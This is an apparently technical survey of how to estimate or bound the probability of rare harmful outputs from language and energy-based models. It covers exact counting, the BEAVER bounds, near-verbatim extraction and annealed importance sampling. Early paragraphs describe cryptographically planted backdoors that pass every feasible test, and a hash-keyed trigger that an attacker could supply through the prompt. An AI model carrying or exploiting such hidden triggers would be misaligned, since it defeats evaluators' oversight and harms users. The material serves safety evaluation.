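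The known hard cases also look nothing like ordinary trained models. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (2018) notes that in one well-known hardness proof, the hard models imitate logic circuits, with at least one hidden variable for every gate. Fitting a model to photographs is unlikely to produce that structure. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* makes a similar criticism of arguments that language models must fail at a task because it is intractable, since worst-case results do not account for the average case.

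Some learned models are easy. A Markov chain fitted to text allows exact computation of many event probabilities, whatever its fitted values. Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm works for a trained Ising model whose weights all favour agreement, as long as any biases all favour the same direction. Chakraborty and colleagues also observe that several published methods run fast in experiments although the problems they address are hard in the worst case. They suggest that the problems tested may belong to an easier subclass, or that the applications never needed a real guarantee, and they call for more research to find out which. None of this shows that large neural networks are easy. The Markov chain and the Ising model are easy because of properties that people can state and check, and nobody has identified such a property for a frontier language model.

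There are also reasons to think that training doesn't exclude hard cases. A user could give a capable model a formula and ask it to choose random values for the variables, check them, and reply in one word if they satisfy the formula and two words if they don't. A model that did this reliably would be carrying out something close to Pachet and Roy's construction, with no change to its weights. The theorem of Kim and colleagues likewise needs only one model, because the hard problem is in the text the model writes.

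Someone could also plant a hard case deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient observer who can only query the model will find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. For some simple types of network, reading the weights doesn't help either. A model can therefore pass every feasible test and still contain inputs that its evaluators would want to know about. These results concern deliberately planted backdoors, so they don't show that ordinary training creates anything similar.

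How much this hardness matters depends on who chooses the prompt. A language model could, on one fixed prompt, write 256 random bits and add a harmful text only if a cryptographic hash function maps those bits to one particular value. Nobody knows a practical way to determine whether any such bits exist, and therefore whether the probability of harm is zero. But if the hash function behaves as intended, the probability is at most a few times 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is small enough to ignore for that prompt. If the model instead reads the bits from the prompt, an attacker who knows the right ones can make the harmful text certain.

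The theorems are therefore less alarming than they sound for ordinary use of an autoregressive model. If a harm never appears in 18,400 samples from the real traffic, then with high confidence it makes up less than 1% of that traffic. But 1% is a great deal of harm for a widely used model, and establishing a smaller bound requires more samples or some known fact about the model. No general-purpose tool can guarantee a small relative error for every model unless P = NP or randomised algorithms are unexpectedly powerful. An evaluator who reports that a harm occurs once in ten million replies, to within a factor of two, should therefore be able to explain which properties of the model, judge and prompts make that estimate possible.

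## Exact probabilities and guaranteed bounds where the model or event has structure

An exact calculation is as accurate for a rare event as for a common one, so an evaluator should prefer it to sampling wherever the model and the judge make it possible. For the row of bits from the previous section, extended to 300 bits, Z is 2 × 3²⁹⁹. We can compute this with 299 multiplications by 3 instead of summing 2³⁰⁰ terms (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). This works because the last bit shares a factor only with the bit before it, so we can sum out the last bit and then repeat this for each earlier bit.

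Event probabilities come out the same way. Only two outputs, 0101… and 1010…, have no neighbouring pair that agrees. Each scores 1, so the probability of this event is 2/Z = 3⁻²⁹⁹, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴³, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce an example. For the event that the first and last bits are both 1, we fix those two bits and sum out the other 298. The answer is 1/4 + 1/4 × 3⁻²⁹⁹, which is a quarter for all practical purposes. (With three bits, the same formula gives 1/4 + 1/36 = 5/18.)

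### Variable elimination and treewidth

The general method is variable elimination. To remove a variable, a program multiplies all the factors that contain it, sums over its values, and stores the result as a new factor, a table with one entry for every combination of values of the removed variable's neighbours. In the row of bits, the table never covers more than one bit. In a 17 by 17 grid, which has nearly as many bits as the row, the tables grow to cover 17 bits and have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 entries, which is still easy to compute. If all 300 bits interact, the first table covers 299 bits and the method saves almost no computation.

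The order of removal affects how large the tables get. Suppose 300 bits form a star, in which one central bit interacts with 299 others that don't interact with each other. Removing the centre first creates a table over 299 bits, but if the others are removed first, no table covers more than one bit. A graph's treewidth is the number of variables in the largest table under the best possible order. It is 1 for the row and the star, and 17 for the grid. The time and memory needed for variable elimination grow exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of variables. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb, such as removing the variable with the fewest neighbours. A bad order takes more time and memory but still gives the right answer.

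A restricted Boltzmann machine with 20 hidden units has a treewidth of at most 20, however many visible units it has. Once the hidden units have fixed values, the visible units don't interact, so the sum over all their settings splits into a product:

Z = Σ exp(Σ cⱼhⱼ) × Π (1 + exp(bᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼhⱼ)).

The outer sum runs over the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings of the hidden units h, and the product runs over the visible units i. Here b and c are the biases of the visible and hidden units, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 820 million simple factors, which an ordinary computer can handle. Each extra hidden unit doubles the number of factors, so exact computation is infeasible with 100 hidden units.

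The judge must have structure too. The probability that three particular pixels are all black takes no more work to compute than Z, because we only drop the terms in which any of them is white. But a neural network that classifies the whole image would act as a single factor over all 784 pixels.

### Counting with random parity constraints

When a small model is too densely connected for variable elimination, an evaluator may still be able to write a logical formula whose solutions are the strings of random bits that lead to an unsafe output. If the model uses 100 coin flips and the formula has 5,000 solutions, the probability of an unsafe output is 5,000/2¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

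The program ApproxMC can estimate such a count using the random parity constraints from the previous section. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) explains, the constraints divide the solutions into small cells of roughly equal size. ApproxMC picks a cell at random and has a SAT solver list the solutions in it. Seven constraints create 128 cells, so 5,000 solutions would average about 39 per cell. If the chosen cell contains 41, the estimate is 41 × 128 = 5,248. Each solution lands in the chosen cell with probability 1/128, and any two solutions land there independently, so the standard deviation of the cell's size is below √39, or about 6. Repeating the process with new constraints and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

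The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N, where N is the true count. For 5,000 solutions and ε = 0.8, that means between about 2,800 and 9,000. This guarantee limits the relative error however rare the event is. Some other approximate counters also scale well, but *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that they give either no guarantee or a one-sided bound that can be arbitrarily loose.

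The formula has to be small enough for the solver. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes roughly 100 logic gates, and each gate usually needs its own variable. Chakraborty and colleagues' figure of almost a million variables would therefore cover about 10,000 such operations, only enough for a small filter or a tiny classifier. The number of variables is only a rough guide, since SAT solvers finish some huge formulas quickly and get stuck on much smaller ones.

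### Hidden Markov models and judges that read left to right

Some judges depend on the whole output but can process it one token at a time. For example, a judge might flag any row of bits that contains 11. A program reading from left to right needs to track only whether it has already seen 11 and, if not, whether the last bit was a 1. Such a program is a deterministic finite automaton, which means it has a fixed number of states and each token leads from the current state to exactly one next state. For the three-bit model, the probabilities of the states change as follows.

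| Bits read | No 11 yet, last bit 0 | No 11 yet, last bit 1 | 11 has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7/18 | 3/18 | 8/18 |

Each row is computed from the one above, because every bit repeats the previous bit with probability 2/3. The final 8/18 matches the scores of 011, 110 and 111, which sum to 8 out of a total of 18. For 300 bits, the calculation takes 299 updates of three numbers.

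A hidden Markov model is a richer model of text that still allows this. It moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. The calculation now needs one number for every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, run it backwards from the end of the text. Let F_t(z, s) be the probability that the automaton will accept the finished text, given hidden state z and automaton state s after t tokens. Then

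F_t(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) Σ P(x | z′) F_{t+1}(z′, next(s, x)),

where the sums run over the next hidden state z′ and the next token x. At the final length n, F is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The cost is proportional to n × m × h², where h is the number of hidden states and m is the number of links between the automaton's states. An automaton that checks for the phrase "gets cold" needs only three states.

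A long list of forbidden keywords doesn't prevent exact computation, although the previous section described a list of patterns that makes the event probability #P-hard. The Aho–Corasick algorithm merges ordinary keywords into one deterministic automaton with about as many states as the keywords have tokens in total. The patterns in the hardness proof fix a few scattered positions and leave the rest open. The natural automaton for them is nondeterministic, meaning the same token can lead to several next states. Rivaud and Pachet point out that their hardness result doesn't extend to deterministic automata, for which counting the accepted texts takes polynomial time. Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent may need exponentially many states.

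Finite automata are also poorly suited to nesting. To check that a reply is valid JSON or SQL, a program has to match every closing bracket to the right opening one, which requires a stack of unlimited height. With two kinds of bracket and a depth of 20, a finite automaton would need a separate state for each of about a million full stacks. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this by computing the probability that a single stack symbol disappears after a given number of tokens, then combining these probabilities for the whole stack. The method gives exact probabilities in polynomial time for hidden Markov models and texts of limited length, and it covers the grammars of many programming and data languages.

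All these calculations work by merging texts. If two beginnings leave the model in the same hidden state and the automaton in the same state, the probabilities for what follows are the same, so one number covers both. A transformer computes its next-token probabilities from the entire text so far, so two different beginnings almost never give the same probabilities for what follows and can rarely be merged. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that neural judges add a separate difficulty, because nobody knows an efficient way to update a judge's verdict after one more token without rerunning it on the whole text.

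### What a stand-in model loses

One response is to train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, then compute probabilities with it. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* by sampling texts from versions of GPT-2 and fitting the hidden Markov model to them. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is the average of ln(P_LM/P_HMM) over texts the language model generates.

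Such an average is a poor measure of error on rare events. Suppose the language model produces a certain harm with probability one in a million and the stand-in with probability one in a billion. This thousandfold error can add as little as about 0.000006 to the divergence. The harm probably wouldn't appear in the training sample unless the sample contained millions of texts. So although the calculation is exact for the stand-in, it puts no limit on the error for the audited model.

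The two systems were built to steer text, where this matters much less. The language model still writes the text, while the hidden Markov model estimates which next tokens are likely to lead to text that meets a given constraint and rules out those that can't. On a benchmark that required certain words to appear in a sentence, both systems met the constraint every time. That only requires the hidden Markov model to be right about what is impossible, so it isn't evidence that the model's other probabilities are accurate.

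### BEAVER

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed bounds for the language model itself. Their program builds a tree of prefixes, in which each branch adds one token. One forward pass (a single run of the network) gives the probabilities of all the tokens that could follow a prefix. BEAVER repeats two steps:

1. It selects the most probable prefix or complete reply that it hasn't yet dealt with.
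2. If this is a complete reply, the judge labels it. If it is a prefix, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds all the possible next tokens to the tree.

The tips of the tree always have a total probability of 1. The lower bound on the probability of an unsafe reply is the total probability of the replies that the judge has labelled unsafe. The upper bound adds everything unresolved, as if all of it would turn out to be unsafe. (Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds for acceptable replies, so each has to be subtracted from 1.)

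In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the judge flags any reply containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. BEAVER stops when every unresolved item has a probability of 0.08 or less.

| Forward passes so far | Progress | Bounds on an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First tokens: `ls` 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, others 0.13 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) labelled safe | 0 to 0.52 |
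| 7 | `echo ~` (0.10) labelled safe | 0 to 0.42 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) labelled unsafe | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The remaining gap of 0.33 is the total probability of eight unresolved items, none above 0.06. This judge flags any reply that begins with `rm` or `chmod`, whatever comes next. Using that fact to label those prefixes immediately would save BEAVER three forward passes and raise the lower bound to 0.17.

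Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER's rule of always choosing the most probable item resolves everything with a probability above the tolerance ε in the fewest forward passes possible for a method that builds the tree one pass at a time. Any such method must expand every prefix above ε, and BEAVER expands only those, because a prefix is always at least as probable as any of its continuations. This doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval, since thousands of items below ε can have a large total probability. In one of their comparisons, a search that favoured branches where it had already found violations left 122 of 300 prompts undecided, compared with 143 for BEAVER's rule, but used 30% more forward passes.

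The 2026 revision of the paper tests five open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task has 300 prompts, all with system prompts written to encourage bad behaviour. The paper judges outputs using a list of 3,294 real email addresses, a rule-based detector of insecure code, and a toxicity classifier. In the table, the widths are for Qwen3-4B and the costs are averages over all five models.

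| Task | Longest reply | Mean width of the interval | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking an email address | 16 tokens | 0.004 | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure C or C++ code | 32 tokens | 0.25 | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 0.22 | 538 | 123 seconds |

The email bounds are tight. Averaged over the prompts, Qwen3-4B's probability of leaking an address lies between 48.3% and 48.7%. Intervals 25 percentage points wide are much less informative, but they can still show whether a prompt leads to unsafe replies more than 10% of the time, the paper's threshold. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many prompts above this threshold as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes.

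That comparison somewhat overstates BEAVER's advantage. The sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it draws and infers nothing about the rest of the distribution. Its budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for about 78 full-length replies. If none of them were unsafe, an ordinary confidence limit would put the probability of an unsafe reply below 4%, with 95% confidence. In return for the computation it requires, BEAVER gives bounds that are certain.

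### Rare harms, long replies and judges that need the whole text

BEAVER's upper bound can't fall below the total unresolved probability. To show that a harm is rarer than one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve more than 99.9999% of the model's probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 50 times as many forward passes but narrowed the mean gap between its bounds only from 0.27 to 0.18.

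These results are for sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution, and the width of the bounds depends heavily on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.7, with sampling restricted to the most likely tokens, the mean width for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.01 for code and 0.04 for toxicity, using about 300 forward passes per prompt. A developer who knows the settings users will get should therefore compute bounds for those settings.

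Long replies are a more basic obstacle. A 500-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so BEAVER would never reach the end of one. Even short refusals are hard to bound, because a model can phrase them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and then computed bounds for the answers that could follow. In 301 cases the reasoning contained a decision to refuse to write toxic text, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one.

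BEAVER can handle long replies if the judge can reach a verdict early that nothing written later could reverse, as with a forbidden word. Many judgements of harm can be reversed by later text, since a reply may quote a threat in order to condemn it. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues avoided this problem by flagging a reply if any beginning of it looked toxic, which is a stricter standard than judging the finished text. The judge must also be deterministic, and the evaluator needs the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for closed models.

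An evaluator who needs only a lower bound can search for harmful outputs. The search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) expands prefixes that are fairly probable and that produce internal activity in the network similar to that of known harmful replies. If the similarity measure is poor, the search finds less, but the bound remains valid. Sampling and the search were each given 1,000 tokens to test Llama 3.2 3B on a request for help with making an explosive. Sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of about 5%, with 95% confidence, while the search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. These limits differ by a factor of roughly 100,000, and the true probability could be anywhere between them. For another model, Phi-4, some of the lower bounds were as low as 10⁻³⁴, which is too low to be useful. Because the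 method proves only lower bounds, it cannot show that a model is safe, however long it runs.

### Near-verbatim copies of a text

Lower bounds have been most informative for memorised text. One forward pass gives the probability that a language model reproduces a passage word for word, but a copy with one comma changed can do as much harm to privacy or copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a model 50 tokens of a training text and ask how likely it is to continue with something close to the next 50. They count a continuation as close if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions turn it into the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² continuations are within two substitutions of the original, too many to check individually.

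The method is a form of beam search. At each step it extends 20 prefixes with each of the 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step it keeps all 800 results and adds up the exact probabilities of those close to the original text. This sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model sampling from its 40 most likely tokens produces a close copy, and it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 14% probability of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly, and at least a 72% probability of producing a close copy.

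The search can be this narrow because memorised text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues look for probabilities of at least 0.001. For a single 50-token continuation to reach that, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. A search that follows the most likely tokens will therefore usually find it. In a test on another passage, the lower bound was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

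Exact matching misses many passages that a model can closely reproduce. For Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that passed the 0.001 threshold only when close copies counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero under the sampling rule. As a control, they ran the method on Wikipedia text written after another model family, OLMo 2, was trained, and found almost no extraction.

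Beam search does much worse on ordinary text, where the probability is spread over many continuations. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) used it to estimate event probabilities for GPT-2 and found a median relative error of 82%, compared with 13% for importance sampling on a similar budget. Cooper and colleagues can also compute an upper bound by adding the probability of every discarded prefix that could still have led to a close copy. This bound is often loose, so they report the lower bound as their estimate. A high lower bound proves that a model will leak a passage, but a lower bound of zero may only mean that the search discarded the right prefix too soon.

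## Estimating the partition function of an energy-based model

When a model has no structure that makes its scores easy to add up, an evaluator can estimate Z by sampling. The simplest method draws outputs uniformly at random, averages their scores and multiplies the average by the number of possible outputs. In the three-bit model, the average score over all eight outputs is 18/8 = 2.25, and 8 × 2.25 gives Z = 18. This method is a basic form of importance sampling, which draws outputs from a convenient distribution called the proposal. Each output gets an importance weight, which is its score divided by its probability under the proposal. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning that its expected value is Z.

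An unbiased estimate of Z can still be useless if it is usually far too low. In the 300-bit row, a uniform draw has about 150 agreeing pairs out of 299, while a typical output of the model has about 199. Only about one uniform draw in 200 million has at least that many. Among a thousand uniform draws, the highest count would usually be about 177, and outputs with 177 or fewer agreeing pairs contribute only 0.4% of Z, so the estimate would usually be hundreds of times too low. It is correct on average only because extremely rare draws have enormous weights.

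Under uniform sampling, estimating Z with a standard error of 10% would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ draws. Each pair agrees with probability 1/2, and it multiplies the score by 2 if it agrees and by 1 if it doesn't. The mean of this factor is 3/2 and the mean of its square is 5/2, so the mean square divided by the squared mean is 10/9. The pairs are independent, so the same ratio for the whole score is (10/9)²⁹⁹, or about 5 × 10¹³. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the squared mean. Averaging n draws divides the relative variance by n, and a standard error of 10% requires reducing it to 0.01.

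### Annealed importance sampling

Annealed importance sampling replaces the single leap from the uniform distribution to the model with a ladder of small steps. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, developed it for statistics, and the physicist Christopher Jarzynski independently described essentially the same method for physical systems. At the bottom of the ladder is a distribution that is easy to sample and has a known partition function, Z₀. At the top is the model. The scores on the rungs between them are usually a blend of the bottom scores f₀ and the model's scores f:

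f_k(y) = f₀(y)^(1−β_k) × f(y)^(β_k), where β_k rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

In the row of bits, the starting distribution is uniform and each agreeing pair multiplies the score by 2^β. This factor is 1 at β = 0, about 1.41 at β = 0.5 and 2 at β = 1. One run goes as follows.

1. Draw an output from the bottom distribution and set the weight to Z₀.
2. Multiply the weight by the output's score on the next rung, divided by its score on the current rung.
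3. Change the output with random moves that leave the next rung's distribution unchanged. Gibbs sampling, for example, redraws one variable at a time from its probabilities given all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the top of the ladder.

The final weight is one estimate of Z, and the evaluator averages the weights from many runs. In the three-bit model with a single rung halfway up, the bottom scores are all 1, so Z₀ = 8. If a run draws 001, which has one agreeing pair, its score rises from 1 to 1.41 and the weight becomes 11.3. If a move then changes the output to 000, the score rises from 2 on the middle rung to 4 at the top, and the final weight is 22.6. If the output stays at 001, the final weight is 16. The average over all possible runs is 18.

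The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. The proof uses the probability that a run is at a given output, multiplied by the average weight of the runs there. On the bottom rung, this product equals the output's score. Step 2 turns it into the output's score on the next rung. Step 3 shifts weight between outputs but leaves each product unchanged, because the moves preserve that rung's distribution. On the top rung, the products are the model's own scores, which sum to Z. Since the products also sum to the expected weight, the expected weight is Z. The argument works for any number of rungs and even for moves that hardly change anything, although short ladders and bad moves make the estimate more variable.

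With 100 rungs on the 300-bit row, and moves that produce an independent draw at every rung, the relative variance falls from 5 × 10¹³ to about 0.4. The average of 100 runs then has a standard error of about 6%. Those runs visit 10,000 outputs, while uniform sampling would need about 10¹⁶ draws for the same accuracy. The variance falls because a step a hundredth as long adds only about a ten-thousandth as much variance to the logarithm of the weight, so a hundred short steps together add about a hundredth as much as a single full-length step.

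Neal showed that if the moves produce independent draws, the number of rungs needed grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Doubling the row to 600 bits would about double the number of rungs, but for uniform sampling it would raise the ratio from 5 × 10¹³ to about 3 × 10²⁷. Real moves rarely produce independent draws, so an evaluator has to divide the computing time between rungs and moves. In Neal's test on a simple six-dimensional distribution, halving the time by making half as many moves per rung gave a relative variance of 2.18, while halving it by using half as many rungs gave 2.72. It therefore seems better to have many rungs with a few moves on each.

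### Tests on restricted Boltzmann machines

The method became a standard tool in machine learning after Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, applied it to restricted Boltzmann machines trained on images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 black or white pixels. Their ladder starts with a machine that has no connections and whose biases match the average brightness of each pixel, so its partition function is a simple product. They used 14,500 intermediate distributions, 10,000 of them in the last tenth of the ladder, and 100 runs per model. For models with 20 or 25 hidden units, they could also compute Z exactly.

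| Hidden units | Sampling steps per training update | Exact ln Z | Estimated ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 279.59 | 279.57 |
| 25 | 1 | 255.41 | 256.52 |
| 25 | 3 | 307.47 | 307.63 |
| 500 | 1 | Unknown | 350.15 |
| 500 | 3 | Unknown | 280.09 |
| 500 | Rising from 1 to 25 | Unknown | 451.28 |

Salakhutdinov and Murray could check three of their estimates against exact values. Two were within 20% of Z, and the third was about three times too high. The weights for the third estimate varied so much that the usual error bar, three standard errors either side, extended below zero. When they increased the number of runs to 10,000, the estimate nearly matched the exact value. The 500-unit estimates took about ten minutes each and had narrow error bars, but nobody could check them against the exact value, which is a sum of 2⁵⁰⁰ terms. Salakhutdinov and Murray warned that error bars calculated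 from the weights could be very misleading.

The method also works for sequences. In *Products of Hidden Markov Models*, Taylor and Hinton (2009) modelled daily rainfall at ten Brazilian weather stations over 90-day seasons by multiplying the probabilities from two or three hidden Markov models. The product of these normalised models isn't itself normalised, and its Z is a sum over 2⁹⁰⁰ possible rainfall records. They estimated Z with 100 runs and 500 intermediate distributions, starting from a hidden Markov model with a single state, for which Z₀ = 1.

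Taking 100 runs through 14,500 intermediate distributions requires at least 1.45 million evaluations of the energy. With a large neural network, this takes a lot of compute but is feasible. It is harder to know whether the runs have found all the outputs that matter.

### Which way the errors run

An unbiased estimate of Z is usually a little too low and occasionally much too high. Its logarithm is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). For the 300-bit row, the logarithm of a single weight is on average about 0.17 below ln Z with 100 rungs and ideal moves, and 17.6 below with uniform draws and no ladder.

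Dai and Du give the general form of this second figure. For any distribution q, ln Z is at least the average of −E(y) under q plus the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out q is. Equality holds only if q is the model's own distribution. One can train a neural network q to raise this lower bound, but Dai and Du warn that such networks tend to miss some regions where the model has high probability, which leaves the bound valid but too low.

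Since Z is in the denominator, a low estimate of Z overstates the probability of a specific output. This was a problem for researchers who compared models by their test-set probabilities, because underestimating Z made a model look better than it was. The error is conservative when an evaluator wants to show that a specific harmful output is rare, but it can produce false evidence that a model is likely to output a memorised password.

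The cautious direction also comes with a guarantee. Suppose an estimate exceeded 20 times Z more than 5% of the time. Those cases alone would contribute more than Z to its expected value, and no negative estimates could bring the total back down, so the estimate could not be unbiased. This is Markov's inequality, and it means that Z is at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence. A named output with score f(y) therefore has a probability of at most

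20 × f(y) / (estimate of Z), with 95% confidence.

The bound holds no matter how well the moves mix. A single estimate of Z covers every named output at once, and any event whose scores the evaluator can add up exactly, such as a list of a thousand forbidden texts. But the evaluator must choose the method before seeing the results. Someone who tries ten ladders and uses the largest estimate needs a factor of 200 instead of 20 to keep the same confidence.

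Splitting the runs into independent batches can make the bound much tighter. The chance that five independent estimates all exceed a × Z is at most 1/a⁵, which is 5% when a is 1.82. An evaluator can therefore divide the smallest of the five estimates by 1.82 instead of a single estimate by 20. For the 300-bit row, five batches of 20 runs would typically give an upper bound a little over twice the true probability. If the weights vary greatly, the smallest estimate may be far too low, which makes the bound loose but still valid.

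Event probabilities have no such protection, because the sampler has to estimate the sum of the unsafe scores as well as Z. The usual estimate is the total weight of the runs that ended at unsafe outputs, divided by the total weight of all runs. It is too high if the runs miss a region of safe outputs and too low if they miss a region of unsafe ones. Markov's inequality doesn't help with the second case, because it limits only how far an estimate is likely to be above the true sum, and here the estimated sum of unsafe scores may be far below the true one.

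A good estimate of Z may also be no help in estimating the probability of an unsafe output. Suppose 10% of a model's probability is in an unsafe region that no run reaches. The estimate of Z is then only 10% too low, which would count as excellent by the standards of the table above, but the estimated probability of an unsafe output is zero. Missing an event with a probability of one in a million lowers the estimate of Z by only one part in a million.

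### Regions that the runs never reach

The most serious failures occur when a model's probability is concentrated in separate regions, called modes, with almost no probability between them. Small moves can't cross the gap, so a run stays in whichever mode it entered lower on the ladder. If every run enters the same mode, the weights agree closely but the estimate is still wrong.

Neal demonstrated this with two bell-shaped modes in six dimensions. The narrower one was half as wide in each direction and held two-thirds of the probability, but only 27 of 1,000 runs ended there. Near the bottom of the ladder, where β is small, the narrow mode's greater height has little effect, and few runs enter its small volume. By the time the height matters, the gap between the modes is too wide for runs to cross. The 27 runs had very large weights that made up for their scarcity, and the estimate of the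 normalising constant was 0.000766, close to the true value of 0.000744. Doubling or quadrupling the number of rungs did not increase the number of runs that ended in the narrow mode.

Neal estimated that an experiment with only 100 runs would have had about a 7% chance of missing the narrow mode altogether. To show the effect of missing it, he took the first 100 runs that had ended in the wider mode. They gave an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020, so the true value was about 26 standard errors away. An evaluator using those runs would have reported the probability of an unsafe output as zero instead of two-thirds if the narrow mode had held the unsafe outputs, or as one instead of one-third if the wide mode had held them. In a model of text, a few memorised texts with very high scores could form such a narrow mode.

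Recent theory describes when annealing is affordable. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, proved a limit on its cost that does not require the model to have only one mode. The outputs must be continuous, with a finite average squared size, and the slope of the energy must change at no more than some rate L. The ladder must also have a finite "action", A, which measures how far and how fast probability has to travel on the way up. The relative error is then at most ε, with probability at least 3/4, after a number of slope calculations that grows no faster than about

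d × L² × A² / ε⁴,

where d is the number of dimensions. (This is the largest of three terms in typical hard cases, and it leaves out logarithmic factors.) Halving the error multiplies this limit by 16. Taking the median of repeated estimates raises the probability of success from 3/4 to any level below 1.

The action A can be enormous. For two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are a distance m apart, Guo and colleagues showed that the action of a standard ladder grows at least as fast as m⁴ × exp(m²/40). Increasing the distance from 20 to 30 raises this expression more than a millionfold. This shows only that their guarantee becomes very weak, since A appears in an upper limit on the computation required, but their experiment suggests that the difficulty also occurs in practice. On a two-dimensional distribution with four modes, annealed importance sampling returned 20.4% of the true Z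 on average, and repeated estimates differed by less than half a percent of their value. Thermodynamic integration, which samples each rung in turn and multiplies the estimated ratios between neighbouring rungs, returned 24%. Both methods gave estimates four to five times too low, with very little spread.

They also tried a different ladder, which reverses the gradual addition of noise, as diffusion models do. Its action stays moderate even when the modes are far apart. Four methods based on it gave average estimates between 92% and 100% of Z, though individual estimates varied much more. However, the slopes on the intermediate rungs no longer have a simple formula, and estimating them can take a lot of computation. For two of the four methods, the known bound on the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. None of these results covers strings of bits or tokens.

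### Running the ladder backwards

A second estimate that errs in the opposite direction can expose some of these failures. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, start at the top of the ladder with the named output and draw hidden units to go with it. They then move down rung by rung, reversing the usual moves and multiplying the weight by the ratio of scores at each step. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that an ordinary upward run would end at that output. Its logarithm is therefore too low on average, while the usual estimate of a named output's log probability is too high on average.

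The two methods gave very different estimates for one restricted Boltzmann machine with 500 hidden units. With 100,000 intermediate distributions and a uniform start, ordinary annealing put the average log-probability of a test image at −106.5 and reverse annealing put it at −150.8, a factor of about 10¹⁹ in probability. Starting from the average pixel values instead, the two estimates were −124.1 and −124.8. Ordinary annealing from the uniform start had therefore made a typical image look tens of millions of times too probable. Someone who had run only ordinary annealing might not have noticed, because its estimates seemed to level off as the number of intermediate distributions increased.

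The lower bound from reverse annealing applies to the distribution of outputs from upward runs, not to the energy-based model itself. The two distributions become equal only as the ladder grows without limit. For one machine with 20 hidden units, the reverse estimate was −164.1, slightly above the exact value of −164.5. The trained machine put 93% of its probability on a single setting of its hidden units, while the upward runs produced more varied images that matched the test data better. For a deep Boltzmann machine trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets, the reverse estimate was too high by at least 6, a factor of about 400.

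This may be an advantage for an audit. If a product generates its outputs by running the same ladder, users get the outputs of the upward runs, and reverse annealing gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of a named output. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence. An evaluator needs a lower bound like this to show that a leak is likely. However, each named output requires its own set of runs, whereas a single estimate of Z works for all of them.

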